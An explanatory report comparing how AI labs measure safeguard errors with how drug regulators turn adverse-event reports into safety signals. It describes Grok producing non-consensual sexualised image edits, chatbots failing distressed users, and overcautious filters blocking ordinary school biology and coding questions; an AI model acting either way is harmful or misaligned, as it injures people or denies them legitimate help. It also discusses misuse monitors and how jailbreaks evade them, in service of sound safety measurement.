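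The improvement is probably real, since the gains on the tests were large and more than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. Its size is less certain, because OpenAI wrote the standard and used an automated grader to produce the scores in the table. When clinicians rated answers themselves, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Better answers also may not lead to better outcomes for the people who receive them.

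The post had no figure for the opposite error, such as ChatGPT answering a novelist's question about a character's suicide with a crisis line. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that problem on X two weeks earlier. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Altman said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised that verified adults would be able to generate erotica starting in December.

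Altman made his promise before OpenAI had published evidence that the new safeguards worked, and the company never said how many people the old ones had inconvenienced. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits accused the company of contributing to suicides and delusions. OpenAI missed the December date for adult content, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely.

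OpenAI has continued to test how its models handle distress. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it ran its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way. It also published dedicated tests for users under 18 for the first time, a year after the Raine family sued the company.

### Grok's image editing

xAI's Grok answers requests in public on X, the social network that belongs to the same company. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit other people's posted images with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and Grok posted the results as public replies.

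The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't establish whether each person had consented or whether the original photograph was already sexualised, so the estimate isn't a count of victims. Even so, a safeguard that allowed anywhere near this many sexualised images had failed.

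xAI's first response, on January 9, 2026, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but it left subscribers free to make the same images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced another, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The rule applied to subscribers too. It had taken about three weeks from the first wave of images.

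xAI published no error rates with the change, but Reuters ran a test. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month. Both samples are small, and the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. But an effective block should have stopped nearly all of these requests. The reporters' results suggest that X had restricted Grok's public replies without fixing the same behavior elsewhere in the product.

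xAI needed far less evidence to tighten this safeguard than OpenAI needed for its cyber filter. Many cyber requests are dual-use, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph. A ban on revealing clothing will block some harmless edits, such as a swimwear advertisement made with the model's permission. That seems a small cost compared with the harm.

Switching a feature off is much quicker than repairing it. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, within days of users posting historically absurd images such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for cases where that made no sense. It said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the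 feature back within a couple of weeks, but Google began restoring it six months after the pause.

### What set the pace

| Safeguard | Main pressure for change | Speed | Overblocking figures from the lab | Missed-harm figures from the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cyber routing | Capability tests, then user complaints | Complaints continued for at least six months | Precision on a difficult test | Share caught on the same test |
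| Codex Auto-review | A fault in new instructions | Reversed in four days | 0.9% of approved actions denied, before the July change | 9.7% of artificial overreach missed, before the July change |
| ChatGPT and distress | A death and a lawsuit | First changes within weeks of the lawsuit | None | Failures on difficult tests |
| Grok image editing | Public anger and regulators | About three weeks | None | None |

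Internal measurement mattered most before release, when OpenAI used capability tests to decide that GPT-5.3-Codex needed a strict monitor. After release, outside pressure had more influence on when labs made changes. OpenAI presumably had some evidence of the weakness in long conversations before August 2025, since it could describe the problem on the day the Raine family sued. xAI could see Grok's replies, but it introduced the stricter rule only after governments had begun to act.

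Outside pressure seems to affect which errors a lab fixes first. Families, campaigners and regulators pushed OpenAI and xAI to stop harmful answers and images. The developers whom OpenAI's cyber monitor wrongly flagged had much less leverage, and their main remedies were a feedback form and an identity check. Lawsuits and regulators may not have caused every change, since labs may already have been working on improvements and can announce them well after the work began.

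Whether labs published both error rates didn't depend on how serious the harm was. OpenAI came closest to publishing both for Auto-review, a convenience feature for programmers, because it could compare the tool's decisions with approvals that people had already given. Such a comparison is harder for suicide risk or cyberattacks, because the lab often never learns what the user intended or what happened next.

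## How does drug safety monitoring turn reports into a signal?

Drug regulators also have to act without being sure what caused a harm. A doctor whose patient loses some hearing after starting a new medicine usually can't tell whether the medicine, an infection or old age was responsible. Regulators collect these suspicions anyway and search them for patterns. A pattern must then pass several rounds of review before it leads to a label change.

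The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out the European Union's procedure for handling signals in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). The guideline defines a signal as information suggesting that a medicine may have a new effect, or that a known effect has changed, if this seems likely enough to justify checking. Evidence that a known side effect is more severe than the label says can therefore be a signal too.

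### From the doctor to the database

Suppose the doctor suspects a medicine called drug X. The doctor can report the case to the national regulator or to the manufacturer, which must pass it on. In Europe, the manufacturer has 15 days to forward a serious case and 90 days for a non-serious one. Patients can also report. This is called spontaneous reporting because it relies on people choosing to come forward, whereas researchers in a trial follow every patient.

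The report ends up in one or more large databases. Europe's database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports on about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its drug reports in a database called FAERS until March 2026, when it moved them to a new system, AEMS. Before the move, FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, including vaccines and cosmetics. The World Health Organization's VigiBase pools reports from national regulators around the world.

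Before counting the reports, staff have to code them with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so that a search for tinnitus also finds "ringing in the ears". They also have to remove duplicates, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same case. EMA checked about 203,000 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025.

Suppose the database contains 20 reports of hearing loss with drug X. That number alone doesn't show the risk. If 2,000 people took the drug, at least 1 in 100 lost some hearing. If 2 million took it, 20 cases could be fewer than would occur by chance. The database lacks a denominator, the number of people who took the drug, and its count of cases is also unreliable because many go unreported. FDA therefore warns against using its reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs. An AI lab, by contrast, can count every request but seldom knows which ones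 led to harm.

### Comparing drug X with other drugs

Regulators get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. If hearing loss makes up a larger share of the reports for drug X than of the reports for other drugs, the difference may be worth investigating. This is called disproportionality analysis, and it needs only four numbers:

| | Reports naming hearing loss | Reports not naming it | All reports |
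|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried out on the UK's database of reports. It divides the share of drug X's reports that name the event by the share for other drugs:

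PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 5% / 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (20 × 99,000) / (380 × 1,000) ≈ 5.2

The two are close whenever the event accounts for a small share of reports, as it does here.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports observed, *O*, with the number expected, *E*, if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. Hearing loss appears in 1,020 of all 100,400 reports, so among the 400 reports for drug X we would expect about 400 × 1,020 / 100,400 ≈ 4.06. In the simplified form now in common use,

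IC = log₂ [(*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½)] = log₂ (20.5 / 4.56) ≈ 2.2

The IC is a base-2 logarithm, so an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many reports as expected and an IC of 2 means roughly four times as many.

These numbers depend on what else people report about drug X, so they don't show that it makes hearing loss five times as likely. If the drug later received 600 reports of headaches, hearing loss would fall to 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the PRR would drop from 5 to 2 even though the risk to patients' hearing hadn't changed. However, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research showing that disproportionality correlates with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies.

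### Small counts and cut-offs

A single report can produce a high ratio. Suppose drug Y has only 20 reports and one of them names hearing loss. That is also 5%, so its PRR is also 5, but that one report could be a coincidence.

One remedy is to calculate a confidence interval and use its lower end. Another is shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards "no association" when it rests on few reports. The halves in the IC formula do this. Adding a half to both 20 and 4.06 changes their ratio little, but adding a half to both 1 and 0.2 more than halves theirs.

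| | Drug X (20 of 400) | Drug Y (1 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5 | 5 |
| Lower end of the PRR's 95% interval | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| IC without shrinkage | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| IC with shrinkage | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Lower end of the IC's 95% interval | about 1.4 | about −2.7 |

Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced the IC in 1998 for the WHO's database. In 1999, the statistician William DuMouchel published a more elaborate form of shrinkage for the FDA's. His method uses the whole database to estimate how often ratios of different sizes occur, then adjusts each drug's ratio accordingly. The result is called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM).

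Each measure has a usual cut-off:

| Measure | Usual cut-off | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared value of at least 4 | Evans and colleagues, 2001 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, often with at least 3 reports | Common practice |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Bate and colleagues, 1998 |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 | DuMouchel's method, 1999; FDA researchers popularised the cut-off a few years later |

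Chi-squared measures how far the four numbers in the table differ from what chance would produce, and is about 60 for drug X. Drug X easily meets the cut-offs for the first three measures, and drug Y meets none of them. These cut-offs are conventions, and they vary. In one validation study, for example, EMA required at least three reports and a lower bound above 1 for the PRR.

EMA's addendum describes much the same trade-off that AI labs face with their classifiers. Low cut-offs take up reviewers' time with false alarms, and high ones delay or miss real side effects. Comparisons of the measures show that performance depends much more on the cut-off than on the formula. To reduce false alarms, EMA prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a real side effect can have a low ratio. For example, a drug that raises the risk of heart attacks by 30% could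 harm many people without reaching a PRR of 2.

EMA also recommends that organisations test their rules on their own database and keep retesting them as the database changes. False alarms seem to become more common the longer a medicine has been on sale, so a cut-off that suits a new drug may lead to wasted effort on an old one.

When a drug crosses a statistical threshold, someone reads the reports, with no immediate effect on patients. The threshold can therefore be much looser than that of an AI classifier, which blocks the user immediately. It needs to be looser because most alarms turn out to be nothing new. When Evans and colleagues applied their method to reports from 1996 to 1998, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, and 13% were probably symptoms of the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

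Some researchers try to weed out false alarms by requiring several measures to agree. Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events*, called a signal robust if it met the criteria for all four measures. That protects against small counts, but all four measures start from the same reports, so they don't provide four separate pieces of evidence. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026), an editorial on nine studies that used FAERS, recommends a better check, which is to repeat the analysis in another country's or region's database. Even then there is some overlap. About 64% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 on marketed medicines concerned cases outside Europe, and some of those cases will also be in FDA's database.

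### How reporting habits distort the numbers

FDA's system captures only a small portion of side effects, according to the trade magazine U.S. Pharmacist. If doctors reported one in ten side effects of every kind, for every drug, all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same factor and the PRR would stay at 5. Uneven reporting, however, can distort the PRR. Doctors may be quicker to report a problem with a new drug than with one they have prescribed for years, and may not think to report hearing loss in an 80-year-old at all.

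Publicity is one cause of uneven reporting. Suppose a newspaper article links drug X to hearing loss, and 40 more patients who had already lost some hearing now report it. The drug now has 60 hearing-loss reports out of 440, and its PRR rises from 5 to nearly 14, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Publicity about the drug in general distorts the PRR less, because it brings in reports of all kinds. The same caution applies to users' posts about Claude Fable 5's overblocking.

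*Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* (Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte, 2026) proposes giving priority to signals that persist from one quarter to the next. This should help avoid prioritizing signals caused by a brief burst of publicity, though a long court case could keep reports coming for years.

Reports about one drug can also hide a signal for another, which is known as masking. Suppose that drug W has 6 reports of hearing loss out of 400, or 1.5%. Other drugs have 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%, so drug W's PRR is only 1.5. But 800 of those 1,000 reports come from a single antibiotic that is well known to damage hearing and has 20,000 reports in total. Without the antibiotic, the comparison group has 200 out of 80,000, or 0.25%, and drug W's PRR is 6.

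Dauner, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* that treating all reports alike can mask real signals and create false ones. Analysts can look within subgroups instead, for example by comparing drugs only among children or within one region. EMA found that this improves sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but it may not help in small ones, where each subgroup contains too few reports.

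### From an alarm to a decision

The European Union follows a fixed sequence of steps to decide what to do about an alarm. The main body involved is the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which advises on the safety of medicines.

| Step | Question | Who decides | Standard time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does anything stand out? | EMA, national regulators or the manufacturer | Monthly to six-monthly screening |
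| Validation | Is there enough evidence of a possible causal link to look further? | Whoever is handling the signal | Not fixed |
| Confirmation | Does PRAC need to examine it? | One PRAC member or a lead country | 30 days |
| Prioritisation | How urgent is it? | PRAC | At a PRAC meeting |
| Assessment | Is there a new or changed risk? | PRAC | Two months for the manufacturer to supply data, two more for review |
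| Recommendation | What should change? | PRAC | Publication within a month |

At validation, reviewers first check whether drug X's label already mentions hearing loss. If it does, there may be nothing to investigate unless the cases look worse or more frequent than expected. The reviewers then read the individual reports for signs that the drug was responsible:

- Timing. Hearing loss that began before the patient took the drug is not a side effect of it.
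- Stopping and restarting. If hearing recovers when the patient stops the drug and worsens when they take it again, the case against the drug is much stronger. Doctors rarely restart a suspect drug on purpose, so such evidence is scarce.
- Other explanations, such as an ear infection or a second medicine.
- Dose. Patients on higher doses should be worse affected if the drug is the cause, although not every side effect behaves that way.
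- Mechanism. A drug that is known to damage nerve cells is a more plausible culprit.
- Consistency. Twenty patients who all noticed a problem in the second week are more convincing than twenty with nothing in common.

Some reviewers use a questionnaire to score each case. The best known, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, has ten questions. A total of 9 or more makes the link between the drug and the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable" and 1 to 4 "possible". The scores make reviewers more consistent, but the answers still depend on what the doctor wrote down.

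With AI safeguards, the cause is easy to establish when a filter blocks a harmless question. But if someone carries out a cyberattack after talking to a chatbot, working out whether the chatbot made a difference is at least as hard as judging what caused the patient's hearing loss.

PRAC decides how urgent a signal is based on the severity of the harm, whether it is reversible, how many people take the drug and whether they include vulnerable groups. It also considers what would happen to patients who stopped treatment and whether they have alternatives, so it weighs the harm of overreacting from an early stage. In the most serious cases, a manufacturer must notify regulators within three working days of establishing that a problem may need urgent action, and regulators can impose temporary measures before the assessment is complete.

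PRAC can recommend a label change, a letter to doctors, a new study, a wider review that might end in the drug's withdrawal, or no action beyond routine monitoring. New reports can reopen a refuted signal, which EMA defines as one for which reviewers could not establish a causal link "at that point in time". Everyone involved must keep a dated record of their analyses, decisions and reasons.

### Finding a denominator

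During assessment, reviewers can use trials, published studies and health records as well as the reports. In the United States, the FDA has built a system called Sentinel to search health records. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (2025) describes Sentinel as active surveillance because the FDA looks for cases in existing healthcare data, with patients' identities removed, instead of waiting for reports.

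Insurance claims and medical records include patients who took a drug and had no problems, so they supply the missing denominator. Suppose the records show that 30 of 200,000 people who took drug X developed hearing loss within a year, compared with 10 of 200,000 similar people who took another drug for the same condition. The risks are 15 and 5 per 100,000. Those figures can help a doctor decide whether to prescribe drug X, whereas a PRR of 5 is of little help.

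Report counts can exaggerate a drug's risk, and comparing rates among users can still miss part of it, as happened with the blood thinner dabigatran. After its launch in the United States in 2010, FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The older alternative, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had less reason to report it. In 2012, FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. But that analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. In 2014, a more careful FDA study of over 134,000 older patients found that dabigatran caused more major bleeding in the gut than warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain and fewer strokes and deaths.

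Records have gaps of their own. They were mostly designed for billing and treatment, so a patient who never mentions mild hearing loss to a doctor won't appear as a case. Researchers also usually need to know what to look for, and spontaneous reports often provide the first hint. (Checking the same records again and again requires special statistical rules, since repeated looks produce more false alarms.)

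### How many signals lead to a change

In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals. They closed 894 of them (74%) without validating them, and only 33 went on to PRAC, the agency's safety committee. The share was also small in the system's first six years, when PRAC assessed 453 of over 26,000 potential signals, according to *Improving the Safety of Medicines in the European Union*. About half of those 453 led to changes in product information, so fewer than 1 in 100 potential signals ended in a new warning or similar update. Reviewers also close a signal when the label already covers it, so the rest were not all mistakes.

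National regulators sent PRAC another 27 signals in 2025, for a total of 60. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended label changes for 26, routine monitoring for 12 and a wider review for one. It was still working on the other 21. The label changes concerned side effects ranging from hepatitis B reactivation with one cancer drug to eyelash growth with another. The wider review covered a chikungunya vaccine and followed reports that elderly people had needed hospital treatment.

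From 2018, a pilot scheme required some manufacturers to search the EudraVigilance database for signals. By the end of 2025, they had sent in 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The European Union has now dropped the requirement to send such notifications. These numbers understate what manufacturers found, because the scheme covered only selected medicines and manufacturers could also report signals in their regular safety reports or by applying to change a label. The results still suggest that having more companies search the same database brings little benefit.

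FDA's figures look very different. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 potential signals that FDA had identified in its database and published between 2008 and 2019. FDA had resolved 413 by December 2021, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. FDA's web page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists only signals that staff have already judged worth evaluating, whereas EMA's 1,201 come from an earlier stage, so the difference doesn't mean that FDA's statistics are more accurate.

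A label change also doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* examined how often other evidence supported FDA's decisions on signals from 2014 and 2015. Relevant published research existed for 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study supported FDA's decision in 17 of those cases (30%). Sentinel had assessed only four of the signals, and none of its assessments supported FDA's action.

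The study offers two explanations: the FDA may have relied on evidence it didn't publish, or it may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. A third is that good research on rare side effects often doesn't exist. About 70% of the publications in the search were reports on one or a few patients, which can't confirm or rule out a risk. Regulators may also be willing to add a line to a label on fairly weak evidence because doctors can still prescribe the drug.

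## How can a lab measure missed misuse and overblocking in real use?

An AI lab can count every request and every block, but errors are harder to count because a wrong decision looks the same as a right one in the logs. Someone has to read the request afterwards and judge whether the decision was right.

Overblocking is the easier error to measure. The wrong blocks all sit in a fairly small pile of blocked requests, and the people behind them have a reason to complain. Missed misuse is scattered through the much larger pile of requests that passed, and an attacker who got a useful answer isn't going to report it. Labs therefore rely on different sources for the two errors:

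| Source | Error | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Offline review of stored conversations | Missed misuse | Finds only what the reviewer recognises, in traffic that the lab keeps |
| Threat investigations | Missed misuse | Start from accounts that already look suspicious |
| Bug bounties | Missed misuse | Show that a hole exists, not how often anyone uses it |
| Reports from outside researchers and governments | Missed misuse | Depend on who happens to look, and whether they tell the lab |
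| Appeals | Overblocking | Come only from users who think an appeal is worth the trouble |
| Complaints | Overblocking | Grow with publicity and often go to someone other than the lab |
| Samples of blocked requests | Overblocking | Leave out people who have stopped asking |
| Outside probes | Overblocking | Reflect the tester's choice of questions |

One source of evidence can be far more reassuring than another. The open competition before Fable 5's launch found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute quickly made progress towards one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from the company's August disclosures that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what is possible. A bug bounty that produces few or no reports is therefore weak evidence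 that a filter has no weaknesses.

### Complaints and outside probes

Complaints about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in spring 2026, were scattered across different places. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes users reporting a surge in false positives on ordinary software development, computational structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. Some users complained on GitHub, where developers report faults in Claude Code, and others complained to companies that resell the model. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, the company behind the editor replied that the error came from Anthropic and that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code".

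If Anthropic had counted only its own appeals, it would have missed that thread. Adding up reports from every channel wouldn't produce a rate, since one developer may post in three places while many others say nothing. Cursor advised trying a different model, which solves the user's problem but means Anthropic may never hear about it.

In an outside probe, the tester chooses the questions and records every result, so the measurement doesn't depend on who complains. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a June 2026 test in which a pseudonymous author sent 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. The filters blocked 43. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from a fault in the test.

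| Subject | Questions blocked | Range consistent with the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 15 in each | 0% to 22% in each |

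The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases of a mixture can exist in equilibrium. The author claims that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, the field it was presumably meant to guard. With 15 questions in each subject, the difference is inconclusive. If the filter were equally likely to block questions in both subjects, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten.

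The overall figure of 36% means little by itself because it depends on the mix of subjects. Leaving out mathematics and philosophy would have raised it. The figure also includes the 11 virology questions, which fall outside Anthropic's definition of a false positive. The test used one product (Claude Code), one fixed prompt and the first 15 questions in each subject at a single point in time, so the results may not apply to a student chatting with Claude in a browser.

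The result for school biology is still convincing. Even the low end of its range is 78%, and it fits with Anthropic's later admission that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The chemistry result is more informative because it suggests the filter also blocked questions well outside biology. A probe like this is also easy to repeat. Running the same 120 questions after the August update would have given outsiders their own measure of the change, so they would not have had to rely on Anthropic's 85%.

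### Comparing groups of users

A lab can look for the same kind of pattern in its real traffic. The table that regulators use to compare drugs works for professions or topics too, and because the lab has the denominator, it can compare actual block rates. Suppose a lab receives 1,000,000 requests in a week, and 5,000 of them come from biology teachers:

| | Blocked | Answered | All requests | Block rate |
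|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology teachers | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 19,400 | 975,600 | 995,000 | 1.9% |

The filter blocks teachers about six times as often as other users. That would justify a closer look but not yet a change, because teachers ask more questions about viruses than most people do, and some of those blocks may be correct. The next step is to read a sample of the 600 blocked questions from teachers. If 98 out of 100 are harmless, the filter is wrongly blocking nearly 12% of what teachers ask.

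The result depends on the comparison group, as it does with drugs. Teachers stand out against all other users, but they might look normal next to hospital laboratories if the filter blocks their requests just as often. An AI lab that compares hundreds of groups will also find some that stand out by chance, so it needs a minimum count or shrinkage, as regulators do.

A block rate can fall even when the filter hasn't changed. Teachers whose biology questions are often blocked may switch to another product. If those who remain ask mostly about timetables and marking, the block rate drops. The lab should therefore track how many biology questions teachers ask as well as how many it blocks.

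Labs can usually work out the topic of a request from its text. A user's profession is harder to identify because most users never state it. Verified accounts in a trusted access programme can supply this information, but their holders already have looser safeguards, so they can't represent other users. People outside the lab can't see the requests or the blocks, so, like the regulator, they can only compare complaints with each other. For example, they can check whether biology makes up a larger share of the complaints about one model than about others.

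### What a random sample can show

In the example above, the lab blocked 20,000 of its 1,000,000 requests. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of those blocked requests and find that 900 were harmless. That suggests about 18,000 of the 20,000 blocks were wrong and 2,000 were right, with a sampling error of about 400 either way. A small team of reviewers can therefore get a good estimate of overblocking in an afternoon.

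They then read a random 1,000 of the 980,000 requests that passed, and none is harmful. The filter may still have missed thousands of harmful requests. If a share *m* of the passed requests is harmful, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them is (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.3%, and 0.3% of 980,000 is about 2,900 requests. The filter caught 2,000 harmful requests, so it may have caught anywhere from about 40% of them (2,000 of 4,900) to all of them.

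Reading more requests narrows the range:

| Passed requests reviewed, none of them harmful | Misses that the sample can't rule out | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,900 | 41% |
| 10,000 | about 290 | 87% |
| 100,000 | about 29 | 99% |

Few labs could have experts read 100,000 conversations a week, and this example makes measurement easier by assuming that harmful requests are fairly common. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the week's traffic would contain ten. Even if the filter let all ten through, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

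One way to get more out of the same effort is to look where misses are most likely. The classifier has already scored every request, and those that scored just below the threshold are the ones it came closest to blocking. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, and reviewers read 1,000 of them and another 1,000 from the rest:

| Passed requests | Number | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
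|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | about 630 |
| Lower score | 970,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 2,900 |

The lab now knows of about 500 misses. The purely random sample would probably not have revealed them, because it would contain only 0.5 misses on average. The lab also has 50 real examples to learn from, and its best estimate of the catch rate falls from 100% to 80%.

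However, the lower limit on the catch rate has hardly moved. The second row is still consistent with about 2,900 misses, so the catch rate could be below 40%. Sampling by score finds the cases that the classifier scored as borderline. A good jailbreak makes a dangerous request look innocent, so the classifier may give it a very low score, which would leave it among the other 970,000.

### Getting a second opinion

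To find those cases, a lab needs a second detector that makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic has begun using the main model for this. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

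On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Because misuse is rare, most of the flags are probably false alarms, so the method is better for choosing which conversations to read than for counting misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, though they give no number.

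A model's assessment of its own conversations may miss misuse, because an attacker who has talked the model into helping may also have convinced it that the conversation is fine. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency and expects companies to keep separate controls alongside self-assessment. An outside classifier understands less of the context, but the attacker has to fool it separately.

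When two detectors search the same traffic, a lab can use the overlap in what they find to estimate roughly how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose detector A finds 100 cases of misuse and detector B finds 80, with 40 cases in common. B found 40% of A's cases. If B also found 40% of all cases, there are 200 in total. The two detectors found 140 between them, so about 60 remain. This only works if the detectors miss cases independently. A disguise that gets past one will often get past the other, and then the true number missed is higher than 60.

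Another approach is to estimate the chance that each of the classifier's decisions is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) does this with probes fitted to the classifier's internal numbers. It trains one probe on the requests and answers the classifier passed and another on those it blocked, because the only possible error is missed harm in the first group and overblocking in the second. The system reverses a decision when the probe estimates a more than 50% chance of error. In all 60 comparisons, decisions matched the intended policy more often with two probes than with a single shared one.

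They tested the method on three publicly available classifiers and two datasets. It caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had let through. It also reduced overblocking in three of the six classifier-dataset combinations. Across all six, the change in the share of safe content blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

A lab can use the same probes to detect changes in its traffic. This helps because a rise in missed misuse doesn't change the number of blocks, so it won't show up in a chart of block rates. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added material from ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In 79 of them, the system returned to its earlier standard after someone labelled fresh examples and refitted the probes, without retraining the classifier.

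These results on benchmark data are promising, but real traffic would be much harder. At the typical first alarm, the new material made up 11.5% of the classifier's input. An attack that accounts for 1 request in 100,000 might never trigger an alarm. The researchers also used a language model to decide which verdicts were wrong, and its decisions differed from human labels on 7% to 8% of items.

### Mistakes by the reviewer

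That last problem affects every method in which a model reviews requests, and most labs have too much traffic to review without one. If the model wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, it will report about 980 misses among 980,000 passed requests even when there are none.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. The company uses language models as evaluators, each checking answers for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or getting facts wrong. The evaluators work offline and don't block anything. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change.

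Over six months, the evaluators flagged about 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy check, and the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff spent considerable time establishing that the answers had not become worse.

The team made three changes to 21 evaluators. Many evaluators now run up to five times on the same answer and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. The team also chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, material failures count. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were correct before the changes, and 43 of 88 (49%) were correct afterwards. Analysts would therefore find more real failures while reading about 2% as many flags.

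Raising the threshold for a flag usually means missing more failures, so Rohlfs and colleagues also wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The final evaluators caught all of them. This is limited evidence because the team deliberately made the examples unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones, which matter most for a filter in biology or cybersecurity. Some evaluators also had only 12 examples, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

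The incident with the upgraded model has a lesson for AI labs that use automated graders. If a lab reports that false positives fell by half but replaced its grader between the two measurements, nobody can tell whether the filter or the grader caused the drop. To guard against this, the lab can keep a fixed set of requests labelled by people and test every new grader on it before using it.

### What investigations add

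Sampling and automated review cover one conversation at a time, while threat investigators follow a person or group across many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases the company found this way. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm, but it considered the work dangerous enough to investigate.

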